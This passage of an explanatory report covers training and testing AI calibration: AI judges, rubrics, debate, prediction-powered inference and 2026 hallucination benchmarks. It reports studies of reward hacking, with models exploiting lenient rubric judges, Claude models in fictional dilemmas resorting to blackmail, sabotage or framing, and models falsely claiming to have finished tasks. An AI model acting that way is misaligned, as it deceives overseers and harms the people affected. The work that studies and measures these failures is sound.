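The correction also holds only for the mix of questions in the graded sample. Suppose unanimous answers are right 95% of the time on arithmetic and 65% of the time on folklore, and the graded sample contains equal numbers of each. The fitted T will give 80% for both, which is too low for arithmetic and too high for folklore. If almost all of users' questions are then about folklore, the model will be overconfident by nearly 15 points, although it looked well calibrated on the sample. Fitting a separate T for each subject solves this but requires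 more graded answers, and T must be fitted again after any further training because the model has changed. T can't be chosen this way for questions without an agreed answer, because there is nothing to grade.

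## AI judges for questions without an agreed answer

A developer can grade trivia answers against a key and forecasts against what happened, but neither method works for questions such as whether a frail patient should accept a risky operation or whether a city should raise its minimum wage. A model's own signals, such as the consistency of its answers, don't help much either, because a model can give the same one-sided answer ten times out of ten. Somebody has to decide what a fair answer would contain, and well-informed people disagree about that too, so nuance is the hardest part of the training to do without human judgment.

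Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk on experiments at OpenAI, describes these questions as fuzzy tasks that may have no single correct answer. For now, developers can pay people to label them and stronger experts to check the labels. Leike expects this to stop working once the tasks are too hard for any expert developers could hire. Most alternatives rely on an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output, and the judge needs a standard to apply.

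### One question and three answers

Suppose a councillor asks a chat model whether the city should raise its minimum wage from $12 to $18 an hour. The median worker there earns $24. The model might give any of these answers:

- Flat: "Yes. A higher minimum wage lifts people out of poverty, and it doesn't cost jobs."
- Over-hedged: "This is a complex issue. Some economists think higher minimum wages may reduce employment, others think they may not, and the effects could depend on many factors."
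- Proportionate: "I'd raise it, but in steps. Many studies find few job losses while the minimum stays below about 60% of the median wage, which is $14.40 here. At $18 it would be 75%, and economists disagree about how many jobs that would cost. If your priority is people who struggle to find any work, go more slowly."

The flat answer presents a disputed claim as settled. The over-hedged answer would pass any check for factual errors, but it could be given about any wage in any city. The proportionate answer expresses doubt where the evidence is insufficient, and it names a priority that would change the advice.

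A program could check the percentages, and an economist could check the claim about the studies, though some economists would say it understates the job losses. Methods for training calibration on facts can cover both claims, but they can't settle whether the city should move in steps. That depends on how much a lost job should count against a raise for someone who keeps theirs, so two economists who agree on every number could still give different advice.

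### Judging by written principles

In 2022 Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, which replaced human labels for harmful content with a short list of written principles. The model wrote an answer, criticised it against one principle and rewrote it, and the researchers fine-tuned the model on the rewritten answers. A model then compared pairs of answers and chose the one that fitted a principle better. The researchers trained a reward model on these choices, as RLHF does with raters' choices. People still wrote the principles and supplied the labels for helpfulness. When the AI judge reasoned before choosing, it was far too confident in its choices, so the researchers limited its probabilities to between 40% and 60% before training on them.

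The list has since grown into a constitution of about 20,000 words, which Anthropic uses in both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to a *Scaling Laws* podcast episode with Amanda Askell, the constitution's main author (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026). Anthropic has also described training Claude's character on broad traits rather than narrow opinions. One such trait is considering many perspectives while being willing to disagree with factually mistaken views.

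A judge that applied this trait would mark down the flat answer on wages. It would have less basis for choosing between two answers that mention the same considerations but weigh them differently.

The people who write an AI judge's principles also decide what it overlooks, because the judge won't correct for a concern they leave out unless it already takes it into account. The readers who gave feedback on Claude's constitution included philosophers, legal scholars, AI researchers and two Catholic priests, according to *Can AI Have a Moral Compass?*, W Magazine's interview with Askell. Someone still pointed out that Claude is too cautious about religion when it discusses grief, though many religious people would find it helpful to hear that their tradition might matter.

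### A rubric for each question

A rubric narrows the judge's instructions to a list of weighted yes-or-no criteria for one question. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), two OpenAI models used a reference answer from the dataset to write 7 to 20 criteria for each question in medicine and science, and labeled each criterion essential, important, optional or pitfall. This saves people from writing the criteria, but it requires a good answer that somebody has already written.

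Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, compute the reward by adding the weights of the desirable criteria an answer meets and the undesirable ones it avoids, then dividing by the total weight. A rubric for the wage question might score the three answers as follows, where the lenient judge accepts a criterion if the answer nearly meets it.

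| Criterion | Weight | Flat | Over-hedged, strict judge | Over-hedged, lenient judge | Proportionate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compares $18 with local pay | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Reports that economists disagree about job losses at this level | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Gives a view and a condition that would change it | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Avoids presenting a disputed claim as settled | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
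| Reward | | 0 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |

The strict judge gives the over-hedged answer almost no marks, while the lenient judge gives it most of them because "some economists" sounds like a report of the disagreement and "many factors" sounds like a condition.

*Autorubric* (2026) tested training on expert-curated criteria, using 402 prompts with complex instructions and an average of 7.44 criteria each. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on 80% of the prompts, and Gemini 3 Flash judged its responses for about $12. The average score on the training prompts rose from 0.774 in the first pass over the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell. A second judge also scored the trained model higher, but the difference was inconclusive. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of work on rubrics, describes an experiment in which combining answer keys for closed questions with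 rubrics for open ones worked better than using either alone.

Most criteria test whether an answer mentions something. An answer that gave five paragraphs to one weak study and a sentence to everything else could therefore meet every criterion in the wage rubric. The rubric's author could add a criterion about proportion, but the judge would then have to decide what proportion is right, and the rubric was meant to avoid leaving such decisions to the judge.

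### Arguments before a weaker judge

In debate, two models argue for different answers and a weaker judge decides between them. A judge who couldn't find a flaw alone may recognise it once an opponent points it out. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes et al., 2024) tested this with questions about long stories that the debaters could read and the judge couldn't. Human judges chose the right answer 88% of the time after a debate, compared with 60% without any help. Weaker models acting as judges did so 76% of the time, compared with 48%.

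Leike describes a related method in which the two sides never reply to each other. One model tries to solve a school mathematics problem correctly and convince a small model that it has. Another tries to convince the small model of a wrong solution. The small model learns to tell them apart. As the training went on, people with 45 seconds per solution judged the solutions more accurately and more quickly. When the researchers trained a solver on correctness alone, people became less accurate at judging its work. But making the solver more readable meant that it solved far fewer problems than it could have.

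Another OpenAI experiment trained a model to point out bugs in code. The model found more bugs than ChatGPT, but when people used its criticisms to judge whether a program worked, the improvement in their judgments was within the margin of error.

All of these experiments used questions with right answers, and the mathematics training needed those answers throughout. On the wage question, assigning debaters to "yes" and "no" would leave the judge to pick one, which would again produce a flat answer. It would make more sense for them to debate one sentence of a draft, for example whether "economists disagree" fairly summarizes the evidence at 75% of the median wage. The judge's weakness could still limit the result. When Leike's team used a small model's labels to train a larger one to predict which answers people prefer, the larger model hardly outperformed the smaller one, though it often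 did on other language tasks.

Leike also suggests making labelled pairs by damaging answers on purpose. Nobody needs to know how good the original was, because the damaged version is almost certainly worse. For nuance, a program could delete the sentence about disagreement from the proportionate answer, or add "perhaps" to every sentence. People would only have to choose the kinds of damage, but Leike says this choice matters a great deal, and realistic damage is hard to produce.

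### Several answers with a probability each

Some questions are open only because information is missing. A patient with a fever who is coughing blood might have tuberculosis, pneumonia or bronchitis, and a good reply lists all three with a probability for each. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (Puri, Damani et al., 2026) extends RLCR, which rewards correctness and calibration together, to such lists. The model writes three different answers with a confidence for each. It earns a point for every right answer on the list and loses the average of the three Brier scores. If it gives tuberculosis 40% and the others 30% each, and only tuberculosis is right, it earns 1 − (0.36 + 0.09 + 0.09)/3 = 0.82. If none of them is right, it loses 0.11.

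Puri and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 25,000 diagnosis questions, many of which had several acceptable answers, and on HotpotQA questions with some of the relevant passages removed. For comparison, they sampled three replies from a model trained with RLCR to give one answer.

| Test | Training | Right answers per three | First answer right | ECE of first answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
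| Diagnosis | One answer | 0.65 | 55% | 0.02 |
| Diagnosis | List of three | 0.77 | 43% | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA | One answer | 0.22 | 17% | 0.13 |
| HotpotQA | List of three | 0.27 | 19% | 0.31 |

The lists included more of the right diagnoses and took less than half as many tokens as three separate replies, but their first answers were less accurate. On HotpotQA, calibration also got worse, because the model tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%. Only 27% of the lists contained the right answer, so calibrated confidences would have added up to about 27%. Lower totals would have earned more reward, but the model rarely tried them during training and so didn't learn to give them.

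Here, people supply a set of correct answers, and a program checks the model's answers against them word for word. That works for a diagnosis, because the patient has a particular illness, but "yes" and "no" on the minimum wage are not competing guesses about a hidden fact. A developer could instead ask the model what share of economists expect large job losses and check its answer against a survey, which would train it to report disagreement accurately. But a view can deserve more or less weight than its number of supporters suggests.

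### How closely AI judges match experts

AI judges do poorly on long answers. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models as judges of research reports, scientific surveys, stories, long chains of reasoning and medical reviews. The texts averaged more than 9,000 tokens, and experts had already scored, ranked or checked them. Most of the tests measured how often the judge and the experts preferred the same text from a pair. Agreement averaged 56% across all models and settings, compared with about 50% for guessing, and the best combination of model and setting reached 67%.

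Help from people raised agreement on some tasks. A reference answer raised it from 55% to 82% when the judge had to decide whether a chain of reasoning ended in the right result. A rubric raised it from 55% to 71% on one set of research reports. Of the six tasks, the closest to judging nuance was deciding which of two medical reviews showed better insight. Agreement on that task was 52% without help and 48% with a rubric.

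The judges also rewarded coverage over substance. One user asked how to simulate an electric field around a molecule whose orientation was uncertain. A report of about 12,000 tokens covered field simulation in general but gave only a few sentences to the uncertain orientation, the difficult part of the problem. Qwen3-Max scored the report 9.26, while the human score was 5.87. Some judges were also sensitive to the order of the texts. When the researchers swapped the order of two medical reviews, GPT-5.2 picked the same position both times in 56% of pairs, which meant choosing a different review.

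The test didn't include the strongest models now available, which may do better. Among the models tested, general ability was a weak predictor of agreement with the experts, and GPT-5.2 agreed with them less often than several cheaper models.

AI judges do much better on narrow questions. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026), 46 people with a degree in the relevant subject graded how well documents answered a search query. The AI judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.79 with their average grades, compared with 0.77 for a second panel of people. The three strong judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used as a reference also agreed with human graders on single criteria about as well as human graders agree with each other. A developer can therefore trust a judge more with "does the answer say that economists disagree?" than with "is the answer balanced?",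 although balance is what the developer wants to know about.

Schmidt and colleagues also found a way to make scores comparable across queries, unlike a reward model's scores. The judge compared documents within each query, then answered the same five yes-or-no questions about each document, from "Is the topic related?" to "Does it treat the topic in depth?". A statistical model used the answers to put all the scores on one scale, which raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. The same step might repair PPO-C, the confidence reward that compares raw scores across prompts, but Schmidt and colleagues tested it only on search results.

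### What AI judges do with a hedge

Human raters tend to mark down hedged answers, and so do older AI judges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) made plain, emphatic and hedged versions of 2,000 answers to factual questions, keeping the content the same. Given the correct answer, the judge marked each version right or wrong. The table shows how often two Llama 3 models marked GPT-4's answers as right.

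| Judge | Answers | Plain | Emphatic | Hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Right | 95% | 90% | 48% |
| Llama 3, 8 billion parameters | Wrong | 53% | 38% | 13% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Right | 95% | 94% | 92% |
| Llama 3, 70 billion parameters | Wrong | 32% | 26% | 24% |

If a developer used these verdicts as the reward, a model that was 50% sure of an answer would average 0.74 from the small judge by stating it plainly and 0.30 by hedging. From the large judge, it would average 0.63 by stating it plainly and 0.58 by hedging. Hedging lowers the chance of a good mark for both right and wrong answers, so the plain version scores higher at every level of certainty. Training would push the model to drop its hedges, quickly under the small judge and slowly under the large one.

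In a separate test, adding hedges to a stronger model's answers switched more than 30% of the AI judges' preferences to a weaker model's answers. People who judged such material went by correctness, which was probably easier for them than for the raters who penalised hedging in other experiments, because the items had clear right answers.

The judges in the 2024 test were GPT-4o and older or smaller models, and the bias was weaker in larger models. Chen and colleagues didn't vary the wording of their texts, so their results don't show whether newer judges still have the bias. The five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 had it. A developer could check any judge in an afternoon by adding "I'm not certain, but" to answers it has already scored and having it score them again.

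### Training against a flawed judge

Mahmoud and colleagues measured what happens when a model trains for a long time against a judge that makes mistakes. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with GRPO on rubrics for medical and science questions. The judge was GPT-4o-mini in some runs and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B in others. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers, but its grades did not affect training.

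Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit on 10% of the medical criteria and 20% of the science ones, as judged by the panel's majority. GPT-OSS-120B did so on about 5% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had newly credited the model with meeting and counted how many the whole panel rejected. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the rejected share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. The reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising while the panel's levelled off.

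A separate medical benchmark showed the same pattern. The model trained with the weak judge scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the other model was still improving at the end. A judge's error rate on ordinary answers is therefore a poor guide to the harm it will do, because training makes the answers it misjudges more common. Larger Qwen models exploited the weak judge just as much.

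The researchers classified 53,447 criteria that the lenient judge wrongly credited on the wage question. In 36% of cases the answer met only part of the criterion, in 35% the judge credited something the answer hadn't stated, and in 29% it accepted a related but different point. About 17% of all cases involved a claim that lacked the reason, contrast or qualifier the criterion required. These mistakes matter most for nuance, since a model can learn that a general remark earns as much credit as a precise qualification. The strong judge made about a seventh as many errors, in almost the same proportions.

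Even training with the strong judge did not make the answers better overall. Strong judges preferred the trained model's answers when they were given the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers when they were not. The trained model's answers covered more of the listed points but were less accurate, less concise and less relevant. The rubrics mostly rewarded mentioning a point, and longer answers with more claims had more room for errors that no criterion penalised.

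Mahmoud and colleagues offer a warning sign for the flawed judge. The model writes ten answers to a question with the rubric in its prompt, then computes how probable those answers would have been without it. The gap between the two probabilities shrinks as the model learns to meet the criteria unprompted. In all four runs the gap followed the panel's score, with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97, and it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where that score peaked. A developer could therefore stop training when the gap is smallest, without paying for a panel. The gap measures only how well the model has absorbed the rubric, so it can't be used to detect what the rubric leaves out.

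### Whether principles carry over to new situations

Nobody can write a rubric for every contested question, so developers need models to learn a general habit from a limited set of examples. The best evidence that this can work comes from research on misbehaviour rather than nuanced answers. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) placed Claude models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time. Training on about 10,000 transcripts in which the model resisted very similar temptations lowered this only to 15%. When the transcripts also included the model's ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and nearly three times as much data lowered it to about 1%.

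In the most efficient training data, a user faced an ethical dilemma and Claude gave careful advice in line with its constitution, so the model itself faced no temptations. This data worked as well as the set of temptations, which had 28 times as much text, and the model also did better on a separate, broader audit. Claude wrote the dilemmas and the advice, then rewrote the advice after rereading the relevant part of the constitution. Without that rewrite, the misbehaviour rate was 19%. Training on documents about the constitution and on stories of well-behaved AIs also helped, and the benefit lasted through later reinforcement learning.

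Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a specification of intended behaviour, then fine-tuned them on examples of good conduct. They found that two models with identical fine-tuning could end up with different values if their specifications differed. So the same set of balanced answers might teach one model to weigh evidence and another merely to mention both sides.

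Lindsey (2026) is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for another team at Anthropic seven months after Kutasov and colleagues' report. Lindsey says that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The two reports are compatible, because Kutasov and colleagues also saw narrow training fail to generalize, and they measured their successes on a few kinds of serious misconduct. A change in how thoroughly a model weighs the evidence on wages would be subtler and harder to notice than a change in whether it commits blackmail. A developer who trained a model on economics questions would have to test it on medicine and ethics before assuming that it weighs evidence more thoroughly there too.

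### How many people the judging still needs

A small expert group would cost far less than the crowds of raters behind RLHF. The 402 prompts in *Autorubric* came with about 3,000 criteria. If an expert needed five minutes per criterion, all of them would take 250 hours, or about six weeks' work for one person. Experts' written comments can also train a reward model with far fewer assessments than scoring every output would require, as Ye and Benton showed using a model in place of the expert. In experiments by Kutasov and colleagues, people wrote the principles and Claude turned them into training data. Written rules also have an advantage over a reward model's learned preferences, because outsiders can read and object to them.

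When a small group writes the rubric, its blind spots affect every answer, and collecting more AI labels doesn't remove them. The group also can't foresee every way a model might meet its criteria with a bad answer, so someone has to keep reading the answers during training. It's uncertain whether AI judges can replace those readers, because they agreed with experts on the medical reviews about as often as random guessing would. Judges from different companies also learn from much of the same text, so a panel of them may agree on the same mistake.

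Expertise also covers only part of what a nuanced answer needs. Economists can judge how strong the evidence on job losses is, and a handful of them could write good criteria for that part of the wage question, but they have no special authority on how much a lost job should count against a raise. Askell told W Magazine she hopes to widen the group with a say in Claude's values as far as possible, first to the major religious groups and political perspectives in the United States and then to other countries. For the wage question, that would mean asking employers, low-paid workers and people looking for work which considerations an answer must include.

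## Testing whether the training worked

A rising reward doesn't prove that a model has become better calibrated. Under a lenient AI judge, the reward can keep rising after the answers have stopped improving, and a model can lower its ECE by sounding equally unsure of everything. A developer therefore needs a separate test:

1. Collect questions with known answers in subjects that the training didn't cover.
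2. Put them to the model as a user would, and record each answer, any confidence it states and any abstention.
3. Check the answers, then compute accuracy, the abstention rate, ECE, the Brier score and AUROC from the same replies.
4. Do the same with the model from before the training, on the same questions.

New subjects matter because calibration often carries over to them poorly, as it did with RLCR. The way the developer asks about confidence also changes the result. Because of ownership bias, pasting each answer into a fresh prompt would make a model look less overconfident than it is with users. The test should also include the instructions that companies give a model when they build products on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, reports that the model follows such instructions more often than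 recent Claude models do when they ask for false claims that seem harmless. A company that asked for an authoritative tone might undo some of the calibration.

A test should measure both accuracy and abstention, because models with equal accuracy can behave very differently. *The RAT* (von Däniken, Saaro and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models that answered questions from passages found by a search system. A model behaved as intended if it answered correctly when the search found the necessary passage, or abstained when the search missed it. The table shows the results for one of the search systems on questions that people had typed into Google.

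| Model | Right answers | Abstained after a failed search | Abstained after a successful search | Behaved as intended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 8B | 23.9% | 4% | 1% | 16% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 24.2% | 38% | 2% | 41% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 24.3% | 51% | 6% | 50% |

An accuracy-only leaderboard, of the kind Kalai and colleagues criticise, would rank these three level.

Asking both versions of a model the same questions removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose accuracy falls from 70% to 69% on 2,000 questions. If each version answered a different set of questions, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.5 points. If both answered the same set, and exactly one version was right on a tenth of the questions, it would be about 0.7 points. The one-point fall could still be luck, and the same test would need about 4,000 questions for a fall that size to be two standard errors.

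### How many answers to check

If a model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, accuracy measured on n of them has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2/n), or 0.4/√n. Reducing that error to one percentage point takes 1,600 checked answers, and covering ten confidence levels in one subject at that precision takes about 16,000.

| Standard error at 80% confidence | Answers at one level | Answers at ten levels |
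|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 64 | 640 |
| 2 points | 400 | 4,000 |
| 1 point | 1,600 | 16,000 |

The number of answers needed varies with the confidence level, from 2,500 at 50% to 475 at 95%, but the total for ten levels spread evenly between 0 and 100% is close to 16,000. Doing this for each of the 57 subjects in the MMLU exam questions would take more than 900,000 answers.

Models also don't spread their answers evenly across confidence levels. If a model states 60% confidence on only one answer in twenty, collecting the 2,400 answers for that level requires asking 48,000 questions.

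Most developers don't need a standard error of one percentage point. If a model states 90% confidence but is right 80% of the time, 64 answers at that level are enough to put the gap at two standard errors. Detecting the same error with the Brier score, which is noisier, takes 256. It is sensible to check a few hundred answers at each of the confidence levels the model uses most and to merge the rare ones.

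### How the choice of groups changes ECE

Suppose a model gives 82% confidence to 100 answers, of which 90 are right, and 88% confidence to another 100, of which 80 are right. If the developer sorts answers into ten groups of equal width, all 200 fall between 80% and 90%. Their average confidence and accuracy are both 85%, so ECE is 0 even though the model is more confident in the less accurate set. With twenty groups, the two sets fall into separate groups, each with an 8-point gap between confidence and accuracy, and ECE is 0.08.

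Very fine groups have the opposite problem. By chance, even a perfectly calibrated model will be right a little too often in some groups and too rarely in others, and ECE adds up these gaps without letting them cancel. The table shows the average ECE such a model would get on 1,000 answers, all with confidence close to 80%, split into groups of equal size.

| Number of groups | Answers in each group | Average ECE with perfect calibration |
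|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 50 | 20 | 0.07 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |

An ECE of 0.07 from 50 groups could therefore be a better result than 0.05 from ten. Published ECEs are comparable only when researchers used similar groups and similar numbers of answers, which is another reason not to rank training methods by the ECE each study reports.

A developer can use simulation to estimate how much of a model's ECE is due to chance. The developer keeps the stated confidences, randomly marks each answer right or wrong, with the stated confidence as the probability of "right", and recomputes ECE. Repeating this a thousand times gives the range of ECEs that a perfectly calibrated model would produce on this test, and the developer can check whether the real ECE falls outside it. The Brier score avoids the problem because it doesn't group answers, but it is harder to interpret.

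### Letting an AI judge do most of the checking

Short answers can be checked against a key, but free-form ones have to be read, and few developers can pay people to read 16,000 of them. An AI judge is cheap, but its mistakes would affect the result. Prediction-powered inference combines a small set of human labels with a large set of machine labels to remove the judge's bias. People mark a random sample of the answers that the judge has marked. The developer calculates how much higher the judge's marks are than the people's on average, then subtracts that difference from the judge's average on the large set.

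Suppose the judge marks 10,000 answers and accepts 78% of them as correct. The judge and people both mark another 400. The judge accepts 308 of these and people accept 276. They disagree on 48 answers: the judge accepts 40 that people reject and rejects 8 that people accept. The judge therefore overstates accuracy by 32 out of 400, or 8 points, so the corrected estimate is 78 − 8 = 70%. The 400 human labels alone would give 69%.

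The two estimates are close, but the 70% estimate is more precise. Its standard error is 1.7 points under the variance formula in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), compared with 2.3 for the estimate from human labels alone. Matching that precision with only human labels would take about 710 labels.

The correction works even with a useless judge. A judge that accepted every answer would mark 100% right in the large set, and its figure for the small set would be 31 points higher than the people's. Subtracting those 31 points from 100% gives an estimate of 69%, the same as the people found.

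A bad judge can still make the estimate noisier. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation* (2026) describes a version that multiplies the judge's marks by a weight, where a weight of 0 leaves the judge out and a weight of 1 gives the calculation above. The estimate is unbiased at any weight the developer fixes in advance, and with a well-chosen weight it is never noisier than one from the human labels alone.

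This works only if people check a random sample. A developer who sent people only the answers that looked doubtful would measure the judge's errors on those answers, which may be quite different from its errors on the rest. Most uses of the method assume that the choice of items doesn't depend on earlier results, according to *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026), though newer versions relax this assumption.

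To measure calibration, the developer also has to correct the judge's error separately at each confidence level. Many judges grade confident text too leniently. Suppose one overstates accuracy by 14 points on answers stated at 95% confidence and by 2 points on answers stated at 55%. Subtracting the average error of 8 points from both would make the 95% answers look 6 points more accurate than they are, hiding some of the overconfidence the test is meant to find. But 400 human labels spread over ten confidence levels leave only 40 for each, so the number of human labels still limits how finely the developer can measure calibration.

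### When the judge adds little

von Däniken and colleagues measured how much a judge's labels add in practice. They started with 200 answers that had full human labels and added up to 5,000 with labels from GPT-4o-mini, using a statistical model that estimates how often the judge errs and allows for it. The answers came from Apertus 8B on HotpotQA questions. Each interval in the table is the width of the range that should contain the true share 95% of the time, and the error is the average distance from the share in the full data.

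| Judge labels added | Right answers: interval | Error | Behaved as intended: interval | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.094 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.118 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.017 |

The intervals narrowed slightly and the errors hardly changed. Since an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of labels, the 5,000 judge labels narrowed the intervals about as much as roughly 35 extra human labels would have for accuracy and 75 for intended behaviour.

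The judge's leniency limited how much it helped. It accepted 32% to 43% of wrong answers, depending on the model that wrote them. For Apertus, which got about 30% of answers right, the basic form of prediction-powered inference would have a standard error of 3.7 points, worse than the 3.3 from the 200 human labels alone. Giving the judge's labels the best weight, about 0.4, would lower it to 3.0. The judge was an old, cheap model, and a stronger one with few false positives would save far more human work, as in the example above.

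Even a newer judge is a weak substitute for human labels when people's preferences are the standard. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference* (2026), GPT-5.2 picked the same answer as people in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons. If each side won about half the comparisons, adding an unlimited number of these labels to 200 human labels would be only as informative as having about 230 human labels. The paper uses a classifier to predict where the judge will agree with people, so that the developer can keep only those labels.

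Developers can also save human labels by choosing what people check. Von Däniken and colleagues found that, for estimating how often a model behaves as intended, it is better to have people check whether the search found the necessary passages than whether the answer was right. If the search failed, the model should have abstained, and a program can check whether it did. If the search succeeded and the model abstained, it behaved wrongly. People need to check the answer only if the search succeeded and the model answered. For Qwen on HotpotQA, checking only the passages gave 66% of the information from checking both, while checking only the answers gave 29%.

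### How the 2026 models do

Because so few calibration figures have been published, most of the evidence on the newest models concerns abstention. Much of it comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently. Its *AA-Omniscience* benchmark (2025) scores models from −100 to 100 by subtracting the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones, with no penalty for abstaining. When the benchmark launched, all but three of the models tested gave more wrong answers than right ones, and the best score was 4.8. GPT-6 Astra later reached 44, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results from 2026.

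The test has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An AI agent wrote them from academic and industry sources, so some of the model's apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key. In October 2026 Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most scores. On the new version, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Gemini 4 Carbon leads with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The company keeps some questions private to detect models trained on the public ones. Across 86 models, public and private scores differed by only 0.2 points on average.

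The published figures are enough to work out how Gemini 4 Carbon and Fable 5.1 handled the questions. The last two columns show how they would score if each wrong answer lost them 3 or 9 points, the penalties Kalai and colleagues use for confidence thresholds of 75% and 90%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Score | Errors cost 3 | Errors cost 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
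| Gemini 4 Carbon | 59% | 5% | 37% | 54 | 45 | 17 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 46 | 2 | −130 |

Fable 5.1 knows more of the answers, but a user who needed to be 90% sure would do much better with Gemini. Fable might abstain more often if the question stated a higher penalty for wrong answers. The benchmark's own penalty of 1 can't distinguish a model that is 60% sure from one that is 95% sure, because both gain on average by answering.

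Artificial Analysis also reports a hallucination rate: of the questions a model didn't get right, the share it answered wrongly instead of declining to answer. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate on the new version, at 4%. On the old version, the lowest was 1%, from a model with only 1 billion parameters that declined almost every question it couldn't answer. The rate is easy to misread because it can rise while a model improves. If a model goes from 50 right, 20 wrong and 30 abstentions to 65 right, 18 wrong and 17 abstentions, it gets more questions right and fewer wrong, but its hallucination rate rises from 40% to 51%.

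Hallucination rates fell in one of the newest models and rose in another. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that its accuracy was 4 points higher. A rate of 92% means that GPT-5.6 Sol almost never admitted that it didn't know. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*, Claude Opus 5 scored 7 points higher overall than Opus 4.8, but it answered more often when unsure, and its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

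Claude Fable 5 led the index at its release in June 2026 but ranked only 15th on hallucination, according to *Behold Mythos!*. Artificial Analysis found that its successor, Fable 5.1, got 67.2% of the questions right, up from 65.4%, but gave a wrong answer to 72.6% of the rest, up from 63.6%. That is about 1.8 more right answers and 1.8 more wrong ones per 100 questions, so the score didn't change. Anthropic found a similar pattern when it tested Mythos 5.1 on factual questions. The model abstained less than Mythos 5, gave more right and more wrong answers, and had a slightly lower net score, within the margin of error.

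These scores don't always describe a single model. Fable 5 passes messages that trigger its safeguards to Claude Opus 4.8, and Artificial Analysis recorded this in about 8% of its test tasks, mostly on scientific questions. On benchmarks that ask models to state their confidence as a percentage, such as Humanity's Last Exam, the leading models are still overconfident.

### What these tests leave out

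All of these benchmarks ask short questions with one right answer. Long answers take more checking, because claims in the same answer tend to be wrong together. If each answer contains 20 claims, and the correctness of any two claims in an answer has a correlation of 0.1, each claim gives about a third as much information as an independent one. Measuring the accuracy of claims made with 80% confidence to a standard error of one percentage point would then require checking about 4,600 claims from 230 answers.

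Contested questions have no agreed answer to compare with the model's confidence. A developer can instead test whether the model describes the evidence the same way to a user who asks why a city should raise its minimum wage and to one who asks why it shouldn't. A well-calibrated model's confidence in the facts shouldn't depend on which side the user seems to favour. But a model could pass this test by giving both users the same one-sided account, and only people who know the subject would notice.

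Agent work, in which a model uses tools to carry out a long task, is even harder to test because each outcome is expensive. GPT-6 Astra costs $7.09 per task on Artificial Analysis' coding index, so 1,600 tasks would cost about $11,000 and 16,000 would cost about $113,000, not including the cost of checking the results. The most useful test would be to ask the agent for its chance of success before the task and again when it reports finishing, then compare both estimates with hidden checks of the work. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is less likely than earlier models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. This is progress on honesty, but it doesn't measure how confident the model should have been.

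Research also requires judgements that no short test covers. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.2 after teams of specialists used it on open-ended scientific problems. The model was very good at reviewing literature and analysing data but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty", and it overrated small variations on existing work. A model could have this fault and still do well on thousands of factual questions.

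### Signs that the training failed

Each common failure leaves some of the usual figures looking good.

| Failure | Figure that can look good | Where the failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| The same confidence for every answer | ECE | AUROC near 0.5 |
| Hedging on easy questions | Share of wrong answers | Hedges on questions the old model always got right |
| Fewer right answers on hard questions | ECE and hallucination rate | Accuracy by difficulty, compared with the old model |
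| Accurate percentages with overconfident prose | Everything computed from the percentages | Readers' estimates with the percentages removed |

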